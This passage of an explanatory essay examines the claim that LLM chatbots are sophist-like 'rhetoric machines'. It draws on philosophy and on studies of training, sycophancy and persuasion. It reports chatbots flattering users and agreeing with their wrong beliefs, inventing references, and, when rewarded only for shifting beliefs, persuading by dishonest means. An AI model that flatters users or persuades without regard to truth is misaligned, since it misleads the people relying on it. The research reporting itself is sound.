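# Large language models as rhetoric machines: persuasion and truth in chatbots

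## The claim that chatbots are rhetoric machines

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is an LLM trained further to answer people. "LLMs are rhetoric machines. They are sophists," Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025). The sophists were professional teachers of argument in ancient Greece, and since Plato their name has stood for people who win debates without caring who is right. Coeckelbergh uses the word in that hostile sense, to say that the goal of these systems is to convince and influence people, not to speak the truth.

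The paper lists five risks that LLMs pose to truth in public life. They produce falsehoods, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a person uses them to deceive. They can spread so much confusion that people can no longer tell true from false, and they can help to isolate people in bubbles where they hear only their own side. They may encourage the attitude that truth does not matter. And by recycling old text, they may keep public knowledge out of date. The passage on rhetoric belongs to the fourth risk, indifference to truth, and draws on an earlier paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, to the output of chatbots. Coeckelbergh accepts this thesis and adds that if developers designed LLMs to produce convincing text, true or not, then they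 designed what Plato would have called producers of rhetoric.

He takes that step in a few sentences, then partly backs away from it, conceding that the argument is "rather unfair towards rhetoric", which has a value of its own. Under the first risk, he writes that LLMs are made to be convincing "without including any aim to produce the truth", yet just before that he says that developers generally intend their models to give true output. These statements can both be true if the first describes the mechanism and the second describes the people who built it, but he doesn't make that distinction. The paper is a conceptual overview and reports no measurements, so evidence for or against the claim has to come from elsewhere.

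*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) invoked the sophists eight months before Coeckelbergh did. It defined a sophist more strictly, as someone who tries to persuade with an argument they know is, or may well be, invalid or based on false premises. Its main example is the "lying machine", a 2010 program that kept separate models of the world and of its audience's beliefs, and used a theory of human reasoning errors to find arguments the audience would accept. Under Coeckelbergh's much looser definition, a system qualifies if it produces convincing text without regard for truth, even if it has no model of its audience and no record of which of its claims are false.

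### Plato's charge against rhetoric

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking, what his skill is. They agree that it produces persuasion. Socrates then points out that teaching persuades too, since someone who learns arithmetic comes away convinced of it. So they distinguish persuasion that gives the listener knowledge from persuasion that gives only belief, and Gorgias accepts that rhetoric is "persuasion for belief, not for instruction". An orator has no time to teach a whole law court about justice, so he can only get it to believe him.

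Plato's Socrates argues that an orator who knows no medicine can be more convincing about health than a doctor, if the audience knows no medicine either. He concludes that the orator has "no need to know the truth of the actual matters", because some device of persuasion will make him look knowledgeable to the ignorant.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates calls rhetoric a form of flattery and says it stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. Medicine aims at the health of the body, while cookery poses as medicine, claiming to know which foods are best for people but giving them whatever tastes good. If a cook and a doctor had to compete before a jury of children, he says, the doctor would starve. Speakers who please their audience prosper in the same way, because the audience rewards what it enjoys and lacks the knowledge to tell the pleasant from the beneficial. The comparison of chatbots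 to rhetoric is useful as more than an insult, because a person comparing two chatbot answers on a subject they cannot check is in much the same position as the children.

Plato did not condemn all persuasion, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) notes that even the *Gorgias* mentions a noble kind of rhetoric, though Socrates and his companions can name nobody who practises it. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that to speak well, a person must know the truth about the subject, what sort of soul each listener has, and which speeches work on it. This kind of rhetoric is the art of communicating truth. The hostile picture of the sophists is also contested. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* defends it, but cites the classicist Michael Gagarin, who holds that persuasion was only one of the sophists' aims and not the most important.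 On a reading of Plato that covers both dialogues, the question about a chatbot is whether anything in how it is made ties what convinces people to what is true.

### How a chatbot is made

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. The model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The result, called a base model, does little except continue text. When Lambert gave one the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Next, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the form of a reply. In the following stage, preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human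 feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the model until its answers score well. A model that had been through these stages answered the same prompt with Bush's name and his dates in office. In the last stage, developers reward the model for answers that pass a check, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem.

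That last stage is recent and has grown fast. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe did not include it. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about 10,000 prompts for it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then made checkable rewards central to its R1 model. In several 2026 recipes, developers go further by training separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then merging their skills into one model.

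These stages differ greatly in how much they favour truth. Prediction favours text that resembles the training text, whether or not that text was accurate. Preference training favours the answer a person chooses, which Lambert notes is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen. It may be clearer, or less wrong. Checkable rewards favour correct answers, but only where a check exists. Some requests have no correct answer. When Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, for example, neither poem could be marked right or wrong. Much of what people discuss with chatbots, from politics to personal decisions, falls between such a poem and a mathematics problem, because it contains facts that someone could check but there is no easy way to check the answer as a whole.

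### Moving the answer and moving the user

A chatbot can win over its audience through persuasion or sycophancy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, uses "persuasion" in the plain sense of getting other people to do, believe or say particular things. A sycophantic chatbot instead adapts its answer to the user, agreeing or flattering when the facts or good judgement call for correction.

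Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. To measure sycophancy, they typically vary a signal from the user and check whether the model's judgement changes to match, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes. They may ask the same question twice with opposite opinions attached, or get an answer and then push back on it. Substantive sycophancy is a shift in judgement towards the user's view, while social sycophancy consists of praise and softened wording, which can leave the judgement unchanged.

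Agreeing with a user is not necessarily sycophantic, since the user may be right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) therefore propose three conditions that must all hold for a response to count as sycophantic. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the response less accurate, less critical of the user's premises, or lacking a correction that was due. Under this definition, neither warmth nor a change of mind in response to new evidence is sycophantic in itself.

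The opinions a chatbot expresses can depend heavily on how the user talks. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a second LLM to play the user. When this simulated user argued a position instead of asking for an opinion, sycophancy became the dominant pattern in 11 of 13 models. A sycophantic model validates whichever side its user takes, so it doesn't push opinion across a population in any single direction. The two exceptions suggest that developers can train sycophancy out of a model.

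*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot shifts people's opinions when it hasn't been told to persuade them. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some participants then spoke aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired, which had been told to hold one of the two positions or given no position. A control group only recorded their own views. Compared with that group, people who heard the case for "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards it, and people who heard the case for "too far" moved 0.38 points towards that view. Even people who spoke with the model without an assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

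Sycophancy, mostly of the social kind, appeared in 87 to 98 per cent of the conversations and had no detectable association with opinion change. When the model was sycophantic, participants felt that it agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive. The null result is only limited evidence that sycophancy doesn't change opinions, because only about one conversation in ten lacked it, the researchers did not assign it at random, and the margin of error leaves room for an effect of half a point in either direction. There is stronger evidence that people's ratings of persuasiveness can differ from how much their opinions change, because this difference also appears between the randomly assigned conditions. Participants found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although one side changed their opinions more than twice as much as the other. "Convincing" can therefore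 mean that people rate an answer highly or that it changes their minds, and preference training rewards high ratings.

Sycophancy and persuasion do not necessarily lead to falsehood. A sycophantic chatbot gives accurate answers to a user who is already right, but its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. Whether a persuasive chatbot does good or harm depends on the position it argues for. Sycophancy mainly preserves errors that people already hold, while persuasion can introduce new errors or correct old ones. Reducing one problem may therefore worsen the other. A chatbot that keeps its position when users push back is less sycophantic, but its mistakes are also harder for users to correct.

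### Three readings of the claim

Coeckelbergh's wording supports reading the claim as one about design: developers build LLMs to convince. The relevant evidence is what developers set out to do and what each training stage rewards. The claim is more plausible if every stage would reward a false answer as much as an equally well-written true one, and less plausible if much of the training uses answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong. How chatbots behave is weaker evidence, because a system built to be truthful can still fail.

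The claim can be read as saying that preference training rewards convincing answers over correct ones, whatever the developers intended. To test this, researchers need questions with known answers and the same model before and after preference training. If people accept more of the model's wrong answers after training, but it is right no more often, training has made it more convincing without making it more correct. If approval and correctness rise together, the claim fails in that case. Lambert's remark about chosen answers that are not correct shows how the problem could arise, but not how often it does.

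On the effect reading, the claim is that people who use chatbots end up with less accurate beliefs. Settling this requires measuring people's beliefs, ideally with random assignment and on questions with known answers. The experiment on feminism shows that a chatbot can change opinions, but it isn't evidence for or against this reading because its question has no correct answer. The result also depends on what chatbot use is compared with. A chatbot with a modest error rate might leave users with more accurate beliefs than if they had asked nobody, but less accurate beliefs than if they had used an encyclopaedia.

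Evidence for one reading of the claim does not necessarily support the others. A chatbot that does not aim at truth could still leave its users better informed, if most of its training text is true and people find true claims convincing. Developers who care only about truth could produce a misleading chatbot if the people who rated its answers missed the errors.

### When two goals conflict

It is easy to show that convincing people and telling them the truth are different goals, but this establishes little. Gorgias unintentionally gives an example while arguing with Socrates. He used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and when the doctor could not get a patient to take medicine or have surgery, Gorgias persuaded the patient to agree. He had no medical skill, but his rhetoric helped the doctor treat people. He then boasts that he could also beat any physician in a contest for the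 post of city doctor, in which case the same skill would put a man who knows no medicine in charge of the sick.

Persuasion and accuracy conflict, in the sense relevant to Coeckelbergh's claim, only if more persuasion causes less accuracy. Comparing different models cannot establish this, because a larger model's size may make it both more persuasive and more accurate. A better test is to push one model to be more persuasive and measure how the accuracy of its claims or of its users' beliefs changes. These measures can differ, since a bad argument can lead someone to a true conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a test that measured the accuracy of claims, in which extra training with a reward model made chatbots more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate.

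A conflict between persuasiveness and good conduct may depend on how the model is rewarded. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour rose substantially when training rewarded a model only for how far it shifted a receiver's beliefs. This reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. The researchers were able to improve both the model's conduct and its persuasiveness by combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that also took account of how the model persuaded.

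## Are language models built to convince rather than to be right?

Coeckelbergh relies on Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, to support his claim when it is read as a claim about how LLMs are designed. They argue from a definition of bullshit and the premise that developers design LLMs to produce convincing text. Other philosophers have disputed both the definition and the premise.

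### The argument from bullshit

In the definition that Hicks, Humphries and Slater adopt, a liar says something he believes to be false and intends his hearer to believe it. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to lead people away from it, but Frankfurt's bullshitter pays it no attention. The bullshitter may be a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound as if he has, or a candidate who says whatever sounds good to voters, and some of what he says may be true. "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise," Frankfurt wrote, in a passage that *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. The student, for example, wants his teacher to think he is reporting what he knows.

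Frankfurt did not always require a bullshitter to deceive the audience about what he is up to. In one of his examples, Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to hide this from him. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish soft bullshit, whose producer has no concern for truth but does not intend to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from hard bullshit, whose producer also has that intention.

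"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially has no intention of conveying truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers made it to produce text that readers cannot tell from human writing. Either way, it does not aim at truth. The paper acknowledges that a rock has no concern for truth either and is not called a bullshitter, but ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a dictionary, produces what look like assertions, and its design makes them effective.

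Hard bullshit requires something like an intention to mislead, which the three philosophers find in ChatGPT's function. Developers refined ChatGPT through a process resembling artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection gives a thing purposes. ChatGPT's purpose would then be to pass as a normal conversational partner, with beliefs and intentions that it may not have. The three philosophers concede that this step depends on controversial views about the mind.

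On this account, even ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit, because the same process produces its true and false sentences. The account rejects the word "hallucination" for the same reason, since the word suggests that a program that normally perceives the world has misperceived it.

Coeckelbergh quotes the phrase "convincing lines of text" from Hicks, Humphries and Slater and moves from there to rhetoric, but in doing so he changes the meaning of "convincing". In their argument for hard bullshit, Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT's goal is to seem like a normal speaker, and expressly deny that it is to convince anyone of the content of what it writes. (Elsewhere they are less careful, and write that it functions to convince readers of the "truthiness" of its statements.) Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, similarly lists indifference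 to what the audience believes among the defining traits of Frankfurt's bullshitter. A politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful doesn't mind whether anyone agrees, as long as they think he means it. Plato's orator, however, fails if the jury votes the other way. A machine that is indifferent to whether its readers agree could therefore be a bullshitter without being a sophist.

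### What text prediction rewards

A language model produces a likely continuation of a text, which is not necessarily a convincing one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer from this basic architecture that the model aims to be convincing and not accurate. But the web contains weak arguments, spam and bad homework, and a model that turned every weak argument into a strong one would be worse at predicting the next word. Because prediction rewards only resemblance to what people wrote, the model picks up both their persuasive habits and their knowledge.

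Predicting probable words can convey a good deal of knowledge. Fisher gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris", which will have appeared in the training text far more often than the same sentence with Berlin, so the probable word is also the correct one. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares this to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. He argues that it is misleading to call a model indifferent to truth when it tracks truth indirectly, with an accuracy that depends on its training data and later fine-tuning. Hicks, Humphries and Slater had already responded to this objection. They accept that true sentences will be likelier than false ones if people are more accurate than chance, but they point out that a good bullshitter also mixes in some truth to be more convincing.

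The two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether tracking the truth amounts to caring about it. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, it matters more how well the model tracks the truth, and especially where it fails to. A reader commenting under Routledge's article pointed out that a compass becomes erratic near the pole, and text prediction likewise becomes erratic where the form of an answer is familiar but its content is rare. Hicks, Humphries and Slater recount that when researchers asked an early ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject, it supplied five references to papers that did not exist. References have a very regular form, with surnames, a year and a sober title, so a model can reproduce the form almost perfectly even when it has seen too little about the subject to fill it in correctly. The result looks as credible as a real reference, even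 if nobody designed the model to deceive.

Routledge also argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing a lyric are indifferent to the truth of their words, but neither is bullshitting. Chatbots have biases, he says, but no motive that threatens respect for truth. As an objection to the idea of soft bullshit, this is partly a dispute about terminology, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater could drop the word "bullshit" and keep their description of the mechanism. It is a stronger objection to Coeckelbergh, because it is hard to see how a chatbot could be a sophist if it has no wish to win.

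Hicks, Humphries and Slater supported their premise by pointing to the failure of early attempts to make chatbots more accurate. In tests from 2023, connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions, improved its simple mathematics only moderately, partly because ChatGPT often had trouble phrasing problems in a usable form. They concluded that an LLM uses a database only to make its responses more convincing. That evidence is now out of date. Developers now also train models with checkable rewards, which give no credit for a convincing wrong answer, so the premise no longer describes the whole process of making a chatbot.

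### When the training text is wrong

A model that learns truths from text also learns the errors in it. Slater recalls in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* that Google's AI summaries once reported that geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day. The model took the claim from The Onion, a satirical news website, rather than inventing it. Few people will follow that advice, but a model can also repeat errors that most people, or even most experts, accept.

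In July 2025, he got firm answers from ChatGPT that the phrase "Beam us up, Scotty" never occurs in any Star Trek production, although it occurs in an episode of the animated series. Either a source in the training text contained the mistake, or the model had wrongly extended a correct statement about the original series to all the others. A researcher who already held the false belief and asked a chatbot to verify it instead of checking a transcript would become more confident in it.

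Repeating a common view can do harm even when nobody has shown that the view is wrong. Slater says that chatbots repeat the widespread view that John Stuart Mill thought everyone should always do whatever has the best consequences. But Mill also wrote that there are things we wish people would do but don't think they are obliged to do. A researcher who takes the chatbot's summary as settled will not look for another interpretation. Slater cites an experiment in which using ChatGPT to solve problems made individuals more creative on average but made their ideas less diverse as a group.

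Slater also worries about true statements. A person can stir up hatred of immigrants by reciting accurate figures about their crimes and leaving out the crimes of citizens, and a chatbot can mislead in the same way through what it mentions and omits. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this, because every sentence is true. Developers who trained a chatbot to make only true statements would still have to consider which ones it selects. Slater's cases are anecdotes and thought experiments, so they don't show how often this happens.

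### Checking before answering

Fisher doubts that Frankfurt's concept fits a program. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but neither is saying anything. If LLMs have no intentions, they don't say anything either, so it is a similar mistake to call them indifferent to the truth of what they say. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't depend on mental states, in which an LLM engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Fiction that a user has asked for does not count.

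By this definition, LLMs bullshit by default, since plain text prediction involves no such assessment, but developers can stop them. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, where Major lost his footing at the water's edge and photographers caught his good-natured smile. In November, it answered the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she didn't know what had changed, and two answers to the same prompt could differ for other reasons.

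She describes several points where a system could add a check. It could compare a finished draft with published sources before the user sees it, and remove or flag whatever does not match. It could recognise a factual question at the start and pass it to a search engine or a calculator. Or it could retrieve a relevant passage and base its answer on it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

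Fisher's definition replaces a question about minds with one about how a system works, which people can investigate. But it can give odd results. She allows that the sources need not be good ones, so a system that looked up The Onion and repeated it would not be bullshitting. Yet a model that answered correctly because developers had trained it on thousands of verified solutions would be bullshitting if it replied without running a check. A doctor who answers from memory hasn't looked anything up either, but her answer still depends on the truth because her training did. Researchers have since tried to measure indifference to truth more directly with a "Bullshit Index", which compares what a model asserts with its internal estimate of what is true.

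### Whose aim counts

Developers' aims are the easiest part of this question to establish. Even Slater, who holds that chatbots bullshit, writes that reducing false output has been a high priority for large technology companies. These companies also have a commercial motive to reduce it. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, recalls that when Google launched its chatbot Bard with a false claim about the James Webb telescope, the share price of Google's parent company fell by more than 7 per cent in a day.

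Coeckelbergh states that developers generally intend LLMs to produce true output, and also that LLMs are made without any aim at truth. Both statements can hold for a model trained only on prediction. Once developers reward correct answers or penalise false ones, their intention becomes part of how they make the model, so the design does include an aim at truth. The second statement still fits some of the training, and subjects where nobody can easily tell which answer is right.

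The argument for hard bullshit leads to a similar result. If selection gives a program its purposes, those purposes depend on what developers select for. Selecting for good imitations of human speech would give a chatbot the purpose that Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe. Selecting for correct solutions would give it the purpose of solving problems correctly, and selecting for answers that people like would give it the purpose of pleasing them, which is much closer to Plato's complaint about the orators. Developers now select for all three in the same model, and no one can determine from its architecture alone which purpose wins when they conflict.

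Users also have aims. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe a student who has ChatGPT write an essay without caring whether it is true, and wants the teacher to think an attentive person wrote it. They say the student is then the bullshitter and ChatGPT is the "bullshit machine". They add that a student who cared about accuracy would not use a program notorious for inventing sources. But they also mention a lawyer who plainly wanted real cases for his brief and was dismayed to discover that most of the ones ChatGPT had supplied did not exist. One person can use a model as a reference work while another uses it as a ghostwriter, so the student's indifference to truth is weak evidence about what developers built.

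### Aristotle's defence of rhetoric

Aristotle held in the *Rhetoric* that a sophist is defined by his purpose rather than his ability. Honest speakers also need to see what might persuade people in a given case. If he was right, an LLM's skill with words is no evidence of sophistry, and the charge depends on what the skill is for. Coeckelbergh concedes that he is being unfair to rhetoric, which points in this direction, but he doesn't develop the idea.

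Aristotle also thought that rhetoric could serve the truth. He argued that true and just things are naturally stronger than their opposites, so when they lose in court, the fault lies with the people who spoke for them. Honest speakers should therefore learn to persuade, especially because some audiences cannot follow a scientific proof, however exact the speaker's knowledge. The *Gorgias* criticizes rhetoric because an orator cannot teach a law court about justice, but Aristotle saw a similar difficulty as a reason to study it.

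If truth does have this natural advantage, building a machine to convince would somewhat favour true claims, because they would be easier to defend. But Aristotle was writing about courts and assemblies, where listeners heard speakers on both sides. A chatbot user often hears only the chatbot's answer, and is often asking because they know little about the subject. Only experiments can show whether the advantage survives under those conditions.

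Aristotle distinguished three means of persuasion within a speech: argument, the speaker's character and the audience's emotions. Argument has the closest connection with truth, since listeners can examine the premises and see whether the conclusion follows. Character, or ethos, persuades by making the speaker seem wise, virtuous and well-meaning. Relying on it is reasonable if people who seem that way are more often right. Emotion can help listeners grasp what is at stake, or distract them from the evidence. A chatbot can use all three, so a persuasive chatbot may or may not be giving people reasons to believe what is true.

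### Credibility without a life behind it

Hinton argues that LLMs can have ethos because, on Aristotle's account, a speaker has to create it in the speech, which makes all ethos in a sense artificial. He sorts the sources of a machine's credibility by how they relate to human sources of credibility. Access to the facts, for example, adds to a machine's credibility much as it does to a person's. He calls tone, style and accent parasitic, because in a person they suggest something about education and experience, and a machine has neither. A further group, including the competence and intentions of the manufacturer, applies only to machines. Hinton calls the creators and owners whose choices shape the machine's voice the "zero persona".

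A language model could become convincing without anyone intending it, partly because readers may judge its prose as they would a person's. Confident, orderly prose is some evidence that a person knows a subject, because people who know nothing about it usually find such prose hard to write. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can write that way about almost anything.

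This explanation fits a paradox Hinton describes, in which students still hand in fabricated citations and lawyers still file them, although chatbots' errors are well known. He suggests that credibility created in the conversation matters more to users than the machine's reputation. He has no measurements to support this, and haste would also explain the behaviour. Another researcher, Henrik Skaug Sætra, gives more weight to reputation and to the companies behind the software, which Hinton thinks users soon forget. Users can also ask the machine to adopt a manner they find credible, within limits set by its makers, which makes them partly responsible for the persona that persuades them.

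While Hinton treats LLMs as speakers, Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that they are full partners in communication. He draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, in which people use speech to reach a shared understanding, from strategic action, in which they choose means to an end already fixed. For Habermas, people who communicate make three claims that others can challenge: that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms they share, and that they mean it. Liars depend on these claims too, because a lie works only if the listener expects the truth.

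Monti argues that an LLM cannot stand behind any of them because it has no experience of the world to check statements against, shares no social life with the user and has no inner states to be sincere about. Users can make sense of its text only by treating it as if its author had reasons like theirs, and any validity the text has comes from the people who wrote the training material. He would like chatbots to show which training sources mattered most to an answer, because that would bring them closer to being able to give reasons as a person can, though not all the way.

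Monti's point about truth is the most open to challenge. A system that runs a calculation or looks up a record before answering can test its statement against something besides its training text, even if it has no experience of the world in Habermas's sense. Such tools don't affect his points about shared norms and sincerity. Even if he is right about all three, it doesn't follow that LLMs are sophists. A sophist acts strategically in pursuit of his own ends, and Monti does not ascribe such ends to LLMs. He calls them "linguistic machines" that affect how people understand their own needs and wants, but for ends outside any shared search for understanding. His political worry is that LLMs could spread particular moral vocabularies throughout public debate and so become a means of domination.

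### Appearance and reality

Two years before he called LLMs rhetoric machines, Coeckelbergh questioned the distinction that the charge seems to need. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argue that the opposing camps in the debate about the chatbot all rely on Plato's contrast between appearance and reality. Each camp makes a claim about what really lies behind the text. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that ChatGPT looked revolutionary to the public but used familiar techniques. Critics say that it appears to understand language but does not. The engineer Blake Lemoine took the fluent conversation of an earlier Google system as a sign that it was sentient.

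Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose to give up the contrast. Drawing on the French theorists Jacques Derrida and Roland Barthes, they argue that a text gets its meaning from its relations to other texts and from its readers, so no author's mind has to guarantee it. On this view, ChatGPT's output is "simply text", which people and machines produce together, rather than an illusion of text or a hallucination. They say that humans and nonhumans, including LLM algorithms, also create truth together. In 2025, however, Coeckelbergh complained that LLMs make up things that have "no relation to reality".

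These positions are compatible up to a point. Much of the 2023 argument is about minds and meaning, and whether a mind lies behind a text is a separate question from whether the text is true. Critics who accuse chatbots of rhetoric need only the ordinary distinction between a claim that people accept and a claim that is correct. For example, a court case that a chatbot cites either exists or does not, whatever one thinks about authors. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel do not deny that there is a world to speak about, and they reject the idea that anything goes.

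The tension is greater on contested questions. In reply to the charge of relativism, they say that people negotiate standards of truth and have to keep renewing them. If chatbots take part in that process, then convincing people helps to determine what counts as true, and the difference between convincing people and being right becomes less clear. Coeckelbergh does not address this in 2025, and explicitly leaves definitions of truth aside. He could restate his complaint using the earlier paper's observation that large technology companies now decide which texts and meanings to include or exclude. The objection to a rhetoric machine would then be that a few companies, and the people they pay to judge answers, set the standard of a good answer for everyone else.

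## How human judgements of answers become a training signal

Preference training uses raters' choices instead of a written definition of a good answer. The finished chatbot's behaviour then depends on what raters reward and how strongly training pushes the model towards it. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

### What raters reward

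Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them tended to go along with the user. In one test, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

To find out whether raters were part of the cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. It got 71.3 per cent of unseen choices right, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement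 with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 per cent.

Raters who like both truth and agreement have to choose between them only when the user is wrong. The researchers therefore collected 266 common misconceptions and used Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to sort them by plausibility. For each one they prepared a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a well-written answer that agreed with the user. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the most plausible misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45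 per cent of the time.

Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction also mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The study was not designed to use people who held the misconceptions themselves, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. Some of their mistakes therefore probably came from failing to see which answer was right rather than from a taste for flattery. The test was difficult because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

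Raters also overlook errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in 900 texts and another group rate the texts' overall quality. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by LLMs. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings the most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

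The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of a sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less.

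Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers might sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone misleads raters. The comparison of error marks is better evidence, although the researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. They also found that a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere at the same rated quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference.

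### When the user deserves agreement

The feature Sharma and colleagues called matching the user's beliefs covers both correct and mistaken beliefs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper that also examines automated judges and personalisation as sources of sycophancy. They returned to HH-RLHF and added two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two models' answers and vote. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study how values differ, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

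An LLM grader classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It also rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said. The main measure, the margin, is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The table gives all figures in per cent or percentage points.

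| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters tend to prefer agreement, but ties are the most common result in every dataset, and much of the preference appears where agreement is right. When users made valid factual claims, raters favoured agreement by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, where an answer went along with a claim it should have challenged, the margin shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also disliked answers that challenged a user who was right, and in all three datasets this dislike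 was at least as strong as their preference for inappropriate agreement.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. When a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won far more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Training a chatbot on moral conversations from Chatbot Arena would therefore reward it for endorsing invalid moral claims, while training it on those from Community Alignment would not. The researchers suggest that the difference comes partly from the instructions and the setting, since someone voting on a public website may pick the answer they like, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer should do.

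The figures for each kind of claim are less certain than the overall margins. Two other LLM graders confirmed that all three overall margins are positive, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers. In the same set of answers, the main grader found inappropriate agreement in 42 per cent and one of the others in 31 per cent.

Even if most of the agreement in the data is deserved, because the users are right and raters prefer answers that say so, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not check it because they did not train any models on the data.

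### From choices to scores

A small lean among raters can turn into a large change in a chatbot, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of how this happens. It begins with the reward model, which gives each answer a number, its reward. Developers usually fit these numbers to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

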